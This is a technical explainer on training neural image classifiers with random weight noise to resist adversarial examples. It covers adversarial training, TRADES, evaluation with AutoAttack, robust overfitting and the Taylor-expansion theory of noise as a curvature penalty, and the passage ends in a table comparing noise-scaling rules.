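# Random weight noise in training as a defence against adversarial examples

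## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and noisy weights

Training with weight noise means adding small random numbers, usually Gaussian with mean zero, to a neural network's weights during training. It is an old regularisation technique for keeping a network from memorising its training data. Research on adversarial robustness uses it for the narrower purpose of keeping the trained network's classifications correct when someone has deliberately altered its input.

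### Networks and attacks on them

An image classifier is a function $f_w(x)$ that maps an input $x$, a list of pixel values, to a score for each class. The weights $w$, often millions of numbers, determine how the pixels turn into scores. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Training uses gradient descent, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on a small batch of images, moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

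The same calculus applies to the input. With the weights fixed, anyone with a copy of the network can compute how the loss changes with each pixel, then shift every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, often looks unchanged to a person but gets the wrong label.

Experiments limit how much the attacker may change an image. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Its pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, this limit is $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, where the norm is the largest change to any single value.

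Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. A single gradient step against each image cut that to 6.4%. The attack was allowed a much looser limit than 8/255, since digits are an easier problem.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

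$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_w(x'), y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's task, to find the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer minimum is the trainer's, to choose weights for which even that loss is small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

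$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_w(x^t), y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel past the limit back to it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the limit, took seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, and updated the weights on the altered images. They repeated the attack on the updated network for each new batch. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under PGD-20, the same attack with 20 steps. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images.

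That loss of clean accuracy is the problem behind TRADES, the method on which much of the later work on weight noise builds. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began with a simple identity. An image fails under attack either because the network gets it wrong anyway, or because the network gets it right but a permitted change can carry it across the decision boundary. Robust error is therefore clean error plus "boundary error", and TRADES gives each part its own term:

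$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_w(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_w(x), f_w(x')) \Big]$$

The left-hand term is the clean loss. The right-hand term is a consistency penalty that compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one, without using the true label. The factor $1/\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Zhang and colleagues varied this factor on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and measured robust accuracy against an attack of 20 gradient steps with a limit of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255.

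| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off worsens as $1/\lambda$ increases. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5. With a larger network and $1/\lambda = 6$, a setting that later papers often copy, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy.

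In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that perturbs training images with Gaussian noise instead of the attack TRADES uses. It kept 94.6% clean accuracy but had only 0.15% robust accuracy. Random changes to the input almost never fall along the few directions an attacker would choose, so a network can learn to ignore random noise and remain vulnerable to attack.

Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The conflict arises because the correct label changes within the attack limit, whereas a photograph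 of a ship is still a photograph of a ship after a change of 8/255. For photographs, the evidence for a trade-off is empirical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 published robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was about 7.6 points lower on average. The most robust of the 98 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so the best models now lose less clean accuracy, but they still lose some.

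### What a robust accuracy figure depends on

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD, because when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

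This turned out to be too optimistic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident in the correct class, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, and PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the network is overconfident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

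Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with fixed weights. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. The figure for TRADES fell relatively little, from 56.43% to 53.08%. But even three points is more than many of the gains that robustness papers report, so it makes little sense to rank one method's PGD-20 figure against another's AutoAttack figure.

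### Robust overfitting

Long training can hurt adversarially trained networks, though it rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning. Past a certain point in adversarial training, the robust loss keeps falling on the training images but rises on the test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust test error was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%. In their reproduction of TRADES, it rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

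Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch, had 43.2% robust error, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from choosing when to stop training. They also tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these did better than early stopping alone. Only extra unlabelled data did better, and only at some epochs.

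*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is much less pronounced at a small attack limit of 2/255 than at the larger limits in common use. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists it as a central failure mode of adversarial training, and says that early stopping and weight averaging (taking the mean of the weights from several moments in training) only partly relieve it.

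Robust overfitting drew attention to the weights. Adversarial training already flattens the loss as a function of the input, since it trains on the worst nearby images. Yet *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reported a network that resisted attack on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images, whereas the gap in ordinary training is under 10 points. Flatness in the input could not account for the difference, so the paper proposed the shape of the loss as a function of the weights as a possible explanation.

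To examine that shape, the experimenters moved the trained weights along a random direction and measured the robust loss at each point, generating new adversarial examples for the shifted network each time. Earlier studies had reused adversarial examples made for the unshifted network, which understates the loss, and had found no clear pattern. The curve was flat up to the best epoch, then grew steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Across training methods, flatter curves also went with smaller gaps.

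However, a small gap does not make a network robust on test images unless the network is also robust on its training images. The early-stopped network had the flattest curve of all but was not the most robust on test images, because it resisted attack on only about 60% of its training images.

### Adding noise to the weights

If sharpness of the loss with respect to the weights is part of the problem, one response is to perturb the weights during training, so that only weights that tolerate perturbation give a low loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses a worst-case perturbation, which takes an additional gradient computation to find. Weight noise avoids that computation by drawing the perturbation at random.

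A single neuron that outputs the weighted sum $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ gives 0.7 when its weights are 2 and −1 and its inputs are 0.5 and 0.3. Weight noise adds an independent Gaussian draw to each weight. If the draws have standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ (the noise scale), they might be 0.012 and −0.007, which would change the weights to 2.012 and −1.007 and the output to 0.7039. Over many draws, the output varies around 0.7 with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2} \approx 0.006$.

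An attacker who may change each input by up to 8/255 can lower the first input and raise the second by that amount. This reduces the output by $3 \times 8/255 \approx 0.094$, about sixteen times the typical effect of the noise. The ratio will be different in a deep network, but this kind of noise clearly does not simulate the attack. That is one reason to combine it with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples.

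For each batch, the training algorithm draws noise $u$, computes the loss and its gradient at $w+u$, applies the resulting update to $w$, and discards $u$. The defences fall into two kinds, depending on what happens after training.

When noise is added only during training, the trained network uses the plain weights $w$. It gives the same answer to the same image every time, and a tester can attack it like any other network. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, with a noise scale of 0.01 and an approximation that replaces the noise in the weight update.

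A network that uses noise at prediction draws fresh noise each time it classifies an image, which makes it a stochastic predictor. Rakin, He and Fan (2018) do this in *Parametric Noise Injection* and learn the amount of noise in each layer during training. Such a network needs to be trained with noise. In one test in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), raising the injected noise to a standard deviation of 0.02 at test time reduced a network to random guessing, and only training with noise restored its clean accuracy.

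One reason to hope that weight noise helps against adversarial examples is that it may lead to flatter minima. Suppose two settings of the weights fit the training images equally well, but one lies in a narrow valley of the loss and the other in a wide one. Noise raises the average loss more in the narrow valley, so training drifts towards the wide one. For small noise, the increase is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, a measure of average curvature. In ordinary training, random weight noise is commonly thought to lead to flatter minima and better generalisation, and *Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (2026), for example, repeats this view.

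Carrying the argument over to robustness takes a further step, since the link between flatness and the robust gap is a correlation, and the success of worst-case perturbations does not automatically extend to random ones. The two can behave quite differently. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared them for networks that must run on imprecise hardware and so tolerate corrupted weights. Worst-case perturbation in training worked better when the corruption was small and poorly when it was large. (Tolerating corrupted weights is of course a different test from tolerating altered images.)

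Weight noise might also make the network harder to attack, and here it matters a great deal whether the noise stays on after training. If it is turned off, the network is fixed and can only be harder to attack if training has put the decision boundary in a better place. Jin and colleagues argue that TRADES moves the boundary away from adversarial examples in one direction at a time because it considers a single set of weights. Noisy weights produce many slightly different boundaries during training, so they expect the final boundary to be smoother. They illustrate this argument with a conceptual drawing, so it is more a motivation than a finding.

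If the noise stays on during an attack, the gradient computed on one draw of the weights is slightly wrong for the next, which makes the attack harder. This can raise measured robustness without making adversarial examples any rarer. Rakin and colleagues themselves criticise some earlier randomised defences for resisting gradient-based attacks only by obscuring the gradient. An attacker can average out the noise. When Croce and Hein tested randomised defences, they computed the gradient 20 times at each point and used the mean.

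## What small Gaussian noise does to the loss

The claim that weight noise penalises curvature relies on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. The expansion gives the average effect of the noise, but the effect in a single training step can be very different. Some of the expansion's assumptions are also doubtful for modern networks.

### The curvature penalty

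Let $L(w)$ be the training loss for a fixed set of images, and let $u$ hold one independent Gaussian draw of standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. Near $w$,

$$L(w+u) = L(w) + \sum_i g_i u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,u_i u_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L/\partial w_i \partial w_j$.

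Now average over the draws, one term at a time. Each $u_i$ has mean zero, so the first-order term drops out. In the second-order term, $u_i u_j$ averages to zero when $i$ and $j$ differ, because the draws are independent, and to $\sigma^2$ when they are the same. That leaves only the diagonal of $H$, whose sum is the Hessian trace. The third-order term contains an odd number of Gaussian factors and averages to zero by symmetry. The first correction therefore comes from the fourth derivatives:

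$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+u)] = L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(w) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^4 L}{\partial w_i^2\,\partial w_j^2} + O(\sigma^6)$$

On average, then, training with small noise is like training without noise on the loss plus $\sigma^2/2$ times the Hessian trace. The formula is still in everyday use. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same penalty for noise on a language model's output scores. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses it to explain why a random change to the weights usually raises the loss: the trace is almost always positive during training. (Some papers leave out the factor of one half, which matters to anyone converting a noise scale into a penalty strength.)

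Suppose a loss with a single weight has two equally low minima, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise penalty is $\sigma^2/2 = 0.005$ times the curvature, or 0.005 for the flat minimum and 0.5 for the sharp one. Even if the sharp minimum's loss were lower by 0.1, the flat one would have the lower expected loss. With that gap, the sharp minimum would be better only for $\sigma$ below about 0.045.

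This comparison ranks the two minima, but it doesn't show that gradient descent gets from one to the other. In a perfectly quadratic valley, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the penalty is constant and has no gradient. The noise shifts the weights only where the curvature varies, at a rate set by third derivatives of the loss. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) makes the related point that averaging over Gaussian noise leaves the curvature of a quadratic unchanged but alters that of a quartic.

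### What a single draw does

Training does not compute the average. It usually takes one draw per batch and uses the gradient at $w+u$, which is

$$\nabla L(w+u) = \nabla L(w) + Hu + \frac{1}{2}\nabla\big(u^\top H u\big) + \dots$$

with $u$ held constant in the third term. The term $Hu$ is the gradient of the first-order term that dropped out above. It still averages to zero, but in any one step it adds a random error with covariance $\sigma^2H^2$, largest along the directions of highest curvature. The curvature penalty comes from the third term, whose average is $(\sigma^2/2)\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$. So the error shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$ and the useful part in proportion to $\sigma^2$, and turning the noise down makes the penalty harder to detect.

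The error in the gradient from one noise draw can be much larger than the penalty's gradient. For one weight with a second and a third derivative of 100 each and $\sigma = 0.01$, the error has standard deviation 1, while the penalty's gradient is 0.005. Averaging about 40,000 draws would reduce the typical error to the size of the penalty's gradient. Training averages over many steps, so the penalty can still have an effect, but each update carries very little information about it.

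Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, suspected that this randomness explains why plain weight noise often helps little in ordinary training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on three image datasets with noise scales of about 0.01. Test accuracy rose from 59.8% to 60.4% on aircraft, from 76.0% to 76.3% on indoor scenes and from 61.7% to 62.3% on retina images. These gains are within or close to the variation between runs. To remove the randomness, they average the gradients at $w+u$ and $w-u$, which cancels $Hu$ exactly.

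The second-order penalty depends only on the mean and variance of independent draws, so the shape of the noise distribution should matter little. In tests, Laplace and uniform noise gave almost the same accuracy as Gaussian noise, but binomial noise cut accuracy on the aircraft images to 11.3%.

### Expanding the output instead

The Hessian trace mixes two effects, and expanding the network's output separates them. Take a network with a single output $f_w(x)$, a target $y$ and the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(f_w(x)-y)^2$. To second order,

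$$f_{w+u}(x) \approx f_w(x) + \nabla_w f \cdot u + \frac{1}{2}u^\top (\nabla_w^2 f)\,u$$

Substituting this into the squared error, averaging over $u$ and keeping terms up to $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(f_w(x)-y\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|\nabla_w f\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\big(f_w(x)-y\big)\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_w^2 f$$

The middle term penalises the squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights, so it is never negative and is large when small changes to the weights change the output a lot. The last term, the residual, multiplies the network's error by the curvature of its output and can have either sign. Together the two terms equal $\sigma^2/2$ times the Hessian trace for that example.

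Classification with cross-entropy has the same structure, except that with two classes and a predicted probability $p$, the output-gradient penalty is multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided about an image and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the penalty falls mainly on images the network is unsure about.

*Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which the residual can be ignored. The first is that the network is flexible enough to fit every training example, so that the error is zero at the minimum. The second is that the second derivatives of the output with respect to each individual weight sum to zero. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$, meet the second condition away from their kinks, because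 the output is then linear in any one weight. Normalisation layers, which most image networks contain, break that linearity.

A single linear layer, which computes $Wx$, is the simplest case. Each output is a weighted sum, like the neuron in the previous section, so independent noise on the weights gives that output variance $\sigma^2\|x\|^2$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values of typical size 0.5, $\|x\|$ is about 28, so $\sigma = 0.01$ produces output noise with standard deviation 0.28.

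This variance doesn't depend on $W$, so under squared error the noise adds a constant to the loss and doesn't change which weights are best. Ho, Leung and Sum (2008) reached a similar conclusion for radial basis function networks, which output a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions. Training these networks with weight noise minimises essentially the ordinary mean squared error, so it cannot make them more tolerant of faults. Noise on the input, by contrast, penalises large weights even in one layer, because it adds variance $\sigma^2\|W_i\|^2$ to output $i$, where $W_i$ is the row of weights feeding that output.

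With two layers, weight noise does start to influence the solution. If the output is $w_2w_1x$, with one weight in each layer, the expected squared error is exactly

$$\frac{1}{2}(w_2w_1x-y)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2x^2}{2}\big(w_1^2+w_2^2\big) + \frac{\sigma^4x^2}{2}$$

The weight pairs (4, 1) and (2, 2) compute the same function, but their sums of squares are 17 and 8, so noise favours the balanced pair. Orvieto and colleagues show that for wider linear networks the equivalent penalty favours low-rank solutions, in which the product of the weight matrices acts along only a few directions. Because identical functions can have different penalties, it is difficult to infer robustness from flatness.

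### The theory of the 1990s

Most of this algebra is about thirty years old. Its early users wanted networks that could run on imprecise analogue chips or generalise better from small datasets, and they did not consider adversarial examples.

Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, expanded the output of a small network under weight noise and found the two terms derived above. Their noise was proportional to each weight, so each term also contained the square of the weight. They predicted from the gradient term that the trained network would depend evenly on its weights and so still work after losing some of them. They expected the residual term to speed up learning early in training, when errors are large.

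Murray and Edwards's experiments broadly agreed with these predictions. They trained 35 networks at each noise level to recognise eyes in small patches of face images. Accuracy on unseen patches rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with noise of up to 40% of each weight. On a second task, recognising letters, networks trained with weight noise also coped better with random Gaussian noise on their inputs. This is an early link between weight noise and tolerance of altered inputs, though only for random alterations. The largest gain came outside the range of the theory, as Murray and Edwards acknowledged that their expansion was not quantitatively valid at 40% noise.

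Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied noise on the inputs. The full second-order penalty is unsafe to minimise directly because its residual term, the error multiplied by the output's curvature, can be negative without limit. Bishop showed that this term averages to zero at the solution, to leading order, because a sufficiently flexible network trained with small noise on a large dataset predicts the average target for each input, up to a correction of order $\sigma^2$. This leaves a penalty on the squared gradient of the output with respect to the input, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a classical way of favouring smooth functions.

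Bishop's result concerns the solution training reaches and assumes the network can reach it. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, tested whether the residual can be ignored in the corresponding analysis of weight noise. They trained large image networks with weight noise, with a penalty on the full Hessian trace, and with a penalty on the output-gradient part alone. The output-gradient penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, by 1.6%, while the other two methods improved it little. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that penalising the residual does harm. The experiment measured only clean accuracy. There is reason to expect the residual to matter at least as much in adversarial training, because networks there often fail to fit their training examples, as the early-stopped network in the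 previous section did.

An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, derived the objective functions for noise on inputs, outputs, weights and weight updates. Input noise encourages the network's output to vary smoothly with the input, while weight noise encourages it to vary smoothly with the weights. Weak output noise only adds a constant to the objective. In An's simulations, input noise improved generalisation on both a regression and a classification task, while weight noise helped only in classification. An attacker changes the input, so smoothness in the weights helps against an attack only to the extent that it also makes the output smooth in the input.

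*Objective functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011) corrects some of this work. It shows that training minimises the expected error of the noisy network when the noise is additive and of fixed size, but not when it is proportional to the weights, as in Murray and Edwards. In the proportional case, a single noisy weight is $w(1+b)$, and the slope of the expected loss is the average of $(1+b)\,L'(w(1+b))$, because changing $w$ also changes the size of the noise. The usual algorithm omits the factor $(1+b)$, so it does not follow this slope on average.

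### Where the expansion fails

The loss $L(w) = w^4$ has zero curvature at $w=0$, so the second-order formula predicts that noise there costs nothing. The true expected loss is $\mathbb{E}[u^4] = 3\sigma^4$. At a general point,

$$\mathbb{E}[(w+u)^4] = w^4 + 6\sigma^2w^2 + 3\sigma^4$$

and the formula captures everything but the last term. That term is a constant, so the error here is harmless for training: the predicted gradient is exact. With $w^6$, the formula also misses $45\sigma^4w^2$, which does change the gradient.

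The kinks of ReLU networks are a more serious problem. For example, the loss $\max(0,w)$ has a second derivative of zero on both sides of its kink, and standard software returns zero at the kink as well, so the computed curvature penalty is zero everywhere. But at $w=0$ the noise truly increases the loss by $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ on average, about $0.4\sigma$, which for small $\sigma$ is much larger than anything proportional to $\sigma^2$. At a distance of $\sigma$ on the flat side, the average increase is still about $0.08\sigma$, and at $5\sigma$ it is negligible.

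Orvieto and colleagues justify the expansion for ReLU networks by letting $\sigma$ go to zero. If $w$ is not exactly on a kink, the probability that the noise carries it across one falls exponentially as $\sigma$ shrinks. But in practice $\sigma$ stays fixed during training, and each ReLU has a kink for each training image, so some kinks are always close to $w$.

Averaging over many images doesn't remove this contribution. The share of images within about $\sigma$ of a given kink is proportional to $\sigma$, and each adds an amount proportional to $\sigma$, so their total is proportional to $\sigma^2$, the same order as the curvature penalty. Itin (2026) therefore distinguishes two Hessians in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*. The first, which automatic differentiation computes, is the average curvature with every ReLU held in its current on or off state. The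 second, which the second-order formula requires, is the curvature of the averaged loss. It also includes the effect of ReLUs switching, which can be positive or negative.

Measurements suggest that the missing part is substantial. In *Curvature in the Looking-Glass*, Duersch, Catanach and colleagues (2024) moved every weight of a ResNet-18 by plus or minus 0.002 at random and recorded the squared change in the gradient, then repeated this with steps twice as large. If the Hessian determined the change, doubling the step would quadruple the result. In the layers followed by ReLUs, the result grew more slowly. No low-order Taylor series can explain this, but random jumps in the gradient at the kinks can, because the number of kinks crossed grows only in proportion to the step. The final layer, which has no ReLUs after it, followed the Hessian. The smaller step was a fifth of the noise scale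 of 0.01 that Jin and colleagues use for their robust networks.

These failures affect only the formula, not noisy training itself. A ReLU network averaged over Gaussian noise is infinitely differentiable, as *SmoothHess* (2023) notes for noise on the inputs. The random shift from $w$ to $w+u$ can cross a kink, so a gradient computed at $w+u$ can reflect the change in slope there, which derivatives computed at $w$ miss.

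Dauphin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this difference affects results. They penalised the size of the loss gradient, which brings the Hessian into each weight update. The penalty helped networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and harmed networks with ReLU, although both reached 76.8% on ImageNet without it. When they replaced the zero second derivative that the software computes for ReLU with a smooth bump, the ReLU network nearly matched the GELU one. Setting GELU's second derivative to zero removed the GELU network's advantage. Any method that replaces sampled noise with computed second derivatives could have the same problem on a ReLU network.

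### How small is small noise?

A noise scale of 0.01 sounds tiny, but it applies to every weight at once. The PreAct ResNet-18 in the experiments of Jin and colleagues has about 11.2 million weights, so the length of the noise vector is

$$\|u\| \approx \sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.01 \times \sqrt{11.2\times10^6} \approx 33$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. Almost every draw has very nearly this length.

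*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) bounds the error of the second-order formula by $\frac{\rho}{6}\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^3$, where $\rho$ limits how fast the Hessian can change with distance. For this network the bound is roughly $6{,}200\,\rho$, which is too large to be useful unless $\rho$ is extremely small.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the worst direction, while random noise spreads over all directions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, the noise has a typical size of only 0.01. If the whole vector of length 33 pointed along the sharpest direction, the second-order increase in the loss from that direction would be 11.2 million times larger. A network can therefore tolerate random noise even when a worst-case weight perturbation of the same length would destroy it. The total penalty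 also depends on the average curvature as a result. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a Hessian trace of 2,000 adds 0.1 to the loss.

In the two-layer linear example, the $\sigma^4$ term also grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. With one output and weights of the usual starting size, its ratio to the second-order penalty is roughly $\sigma^2$ times the number of hidden units. For 512 units, this ratio is 0.05 at $\sigma = 0.01$ and about 5 at $\sigma = 0.1$, where the supposedly negligible term dominates. The term's average does not depend on the weights here, but it reflects random variation that disrupts individual updates. In experiments by Orvieto and colleagues, training with noise on all weights minimised the predicted penalised loss with 50 hidden units but not with 300.

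Measurement is therefore the best way to tell whether a noise scale counts as small. Zhang, Li and Ju took fine-tuned networks, averaged the increase in training loss over 100 noise draws, and compared it with $\sigma^2/2$ times the measured Hessian trace. They chose the noise range separately for each architecture, and within those ranges the two values differed by less than 3%. This is good evidence that the formula estimates the increase in loss well. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because training follows the gradient of the penalty and these networks had not been adversarially trained.

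Accuracy figures from Jacobson and colleagues show how quickly noise can become too large to treat as small. They trained a ResNet-18 without noise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, then added noise scaled to the largest weight in each filter.

| Relative noise scale at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% |
| 0.02 | 77.2% |
| 0.03 | 72.0% |
| 0.05 | 56.2% |
| 0.07 | 47.1% |

If the drop in accuracy were proportional to $\sigma^2$, the 2.1-point drop at 0.02 would imply drops of about 5 points at 0.03 and 13 at 0.05. The actual drops were 7 and 23 points. Accuracy need not follow the loss exactly, but the second-order approximation appears to be unreliable for this network once the relative noise scale reaches 0.03.

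## Setting up training with weight noise

Adding weight noise to adversarial training takes only a few lines of code, but drawing the noise at the wrong point changes what the network is trained to do, and the same nominal noise scale can produce very different amounts of noise. Most experiments on when to draw the noise and how to scale it used ordinary training and measured clean accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

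### The basic loop

For each batch of images, the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. Draw $u$, one independent Gaussian number of standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight.
2. Use PGD to build an adversarial example $x'$ from each image, attacking the network with weights $w+u$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on $x'$ with respect to the weights, at $w+u$.
4. Apply that gradient to the plain weights: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(f_{w+u}(x'), y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
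5. Discard $u$.

Over many batches, the loop lowers the average robust loss of the noisy networks around $w$:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_u\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_{w+u}(x'), y) \Big]$$

If step 2 omits the noise, the adversarial examples are computed against $w$ and are weaker against $w+u$. Training then flattens the loss on a fixed set of altered images, and this loss is lower than the noisy network's robust loss. How much this matters is unclear. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the worst-case method described below, also attacks the plain weights by default, and attacking the perturbed weights instead improved AWP only slightly. But AWP's perturbations are much smaller than typical random noise, so the mismatch could matter more with random noise.

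If step 3 omits the noise, the curvature penalty disappears. The noise then only varies the adversarial examples, which are slightly too weak because they are made for a different network from the one being trained.

If the program does not remove $u$ after each update, the noise accumulates. After $T$ updates, each weight has drifted by about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ unless the gradients pull it back. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and 78,000 updates (200 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128), the drift is about 2.8, far larger than a typical weight.

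TRADES compares the outputs for a clean and an altered image, so both outputs should use the same draw of weight noise. With separate draws, the outputs differ even when the images are identical. If the penalty is a squared difference, this adds about $2\sigma^2\|\nabla_w f\|^2$ to it.

### One draw or several

Using $k$ independent draws per batch instead of one divides the variance of the random error $Hu$ by $k$, but needs $k$ gradients.

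The pairing of $u$ with $-u$ by Zhang, Li and Ju removes that error entirely. Their full method, noise stability optimisation, averages $k$ such pairs:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big[\nabla L(w+u_j) + \nabla L(w-u_j)\Big]$$

In the one-weight example of the previous section, the error from a single draw was 200 times the penalty's gradient (1 against 0.005). With a pair, the random part has a standard deviation of only about 0.007. One pair is therefore as informative about the penalty as 20,000 independent draws. (Real training also has random variation between batches of images, which pairing does nothing to reduce.)

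Pairing also raised test accuracy on the three datasets where plain noise had helped little, from 60.4% to 62.3% for aircraft, from 76.3% to 77.4% for indoor scenes and from 62.3% to 66.6% for retina images. Pairing requires a second gradient, so Zhang, Li and Ju also compared it with two independent draws, which take the same amount of computation. Pairing was still 3.6 points better on average. Using two pairs instead of one added another 1.2 points.

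### One noise scale or many

In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but noise with a single $\sigma$ becomes ten times smaller relative to the weights in the first layer and ten times larger in the second. *SmoothOut* (2018) points out that layers in practice differ greatly in the size of their weights, so a constant noise strength is too much for some and too little for others. It therefore scales the noise in each filter (the group of weights that produces one output channel) to the filter's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

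Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) also scale noise by filter in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. They point out that in networks with normalisation layers, rescaling the weights doesn't change the loss. With a fixed $\sigma$, training could therefore reduce the effect of the noise just by making the weights larger.

Different papers scale the noise in different ways, so their noise scales are not comparable. Take a filter with 4,608 weights, the largest size in a ResNet-18, and suppose the weights are Gaussian with variance 2/4,608, a common choice at the start of training. A nominal scale of 0.01 then gives the following amounts of noise:

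| Scaling rule | Standard deviation of the noise on each weight | Length of noise relative to filter |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed value | 0.01 | 48% |
| Li and colleagues | 0.01 × length of the filter | 68% |
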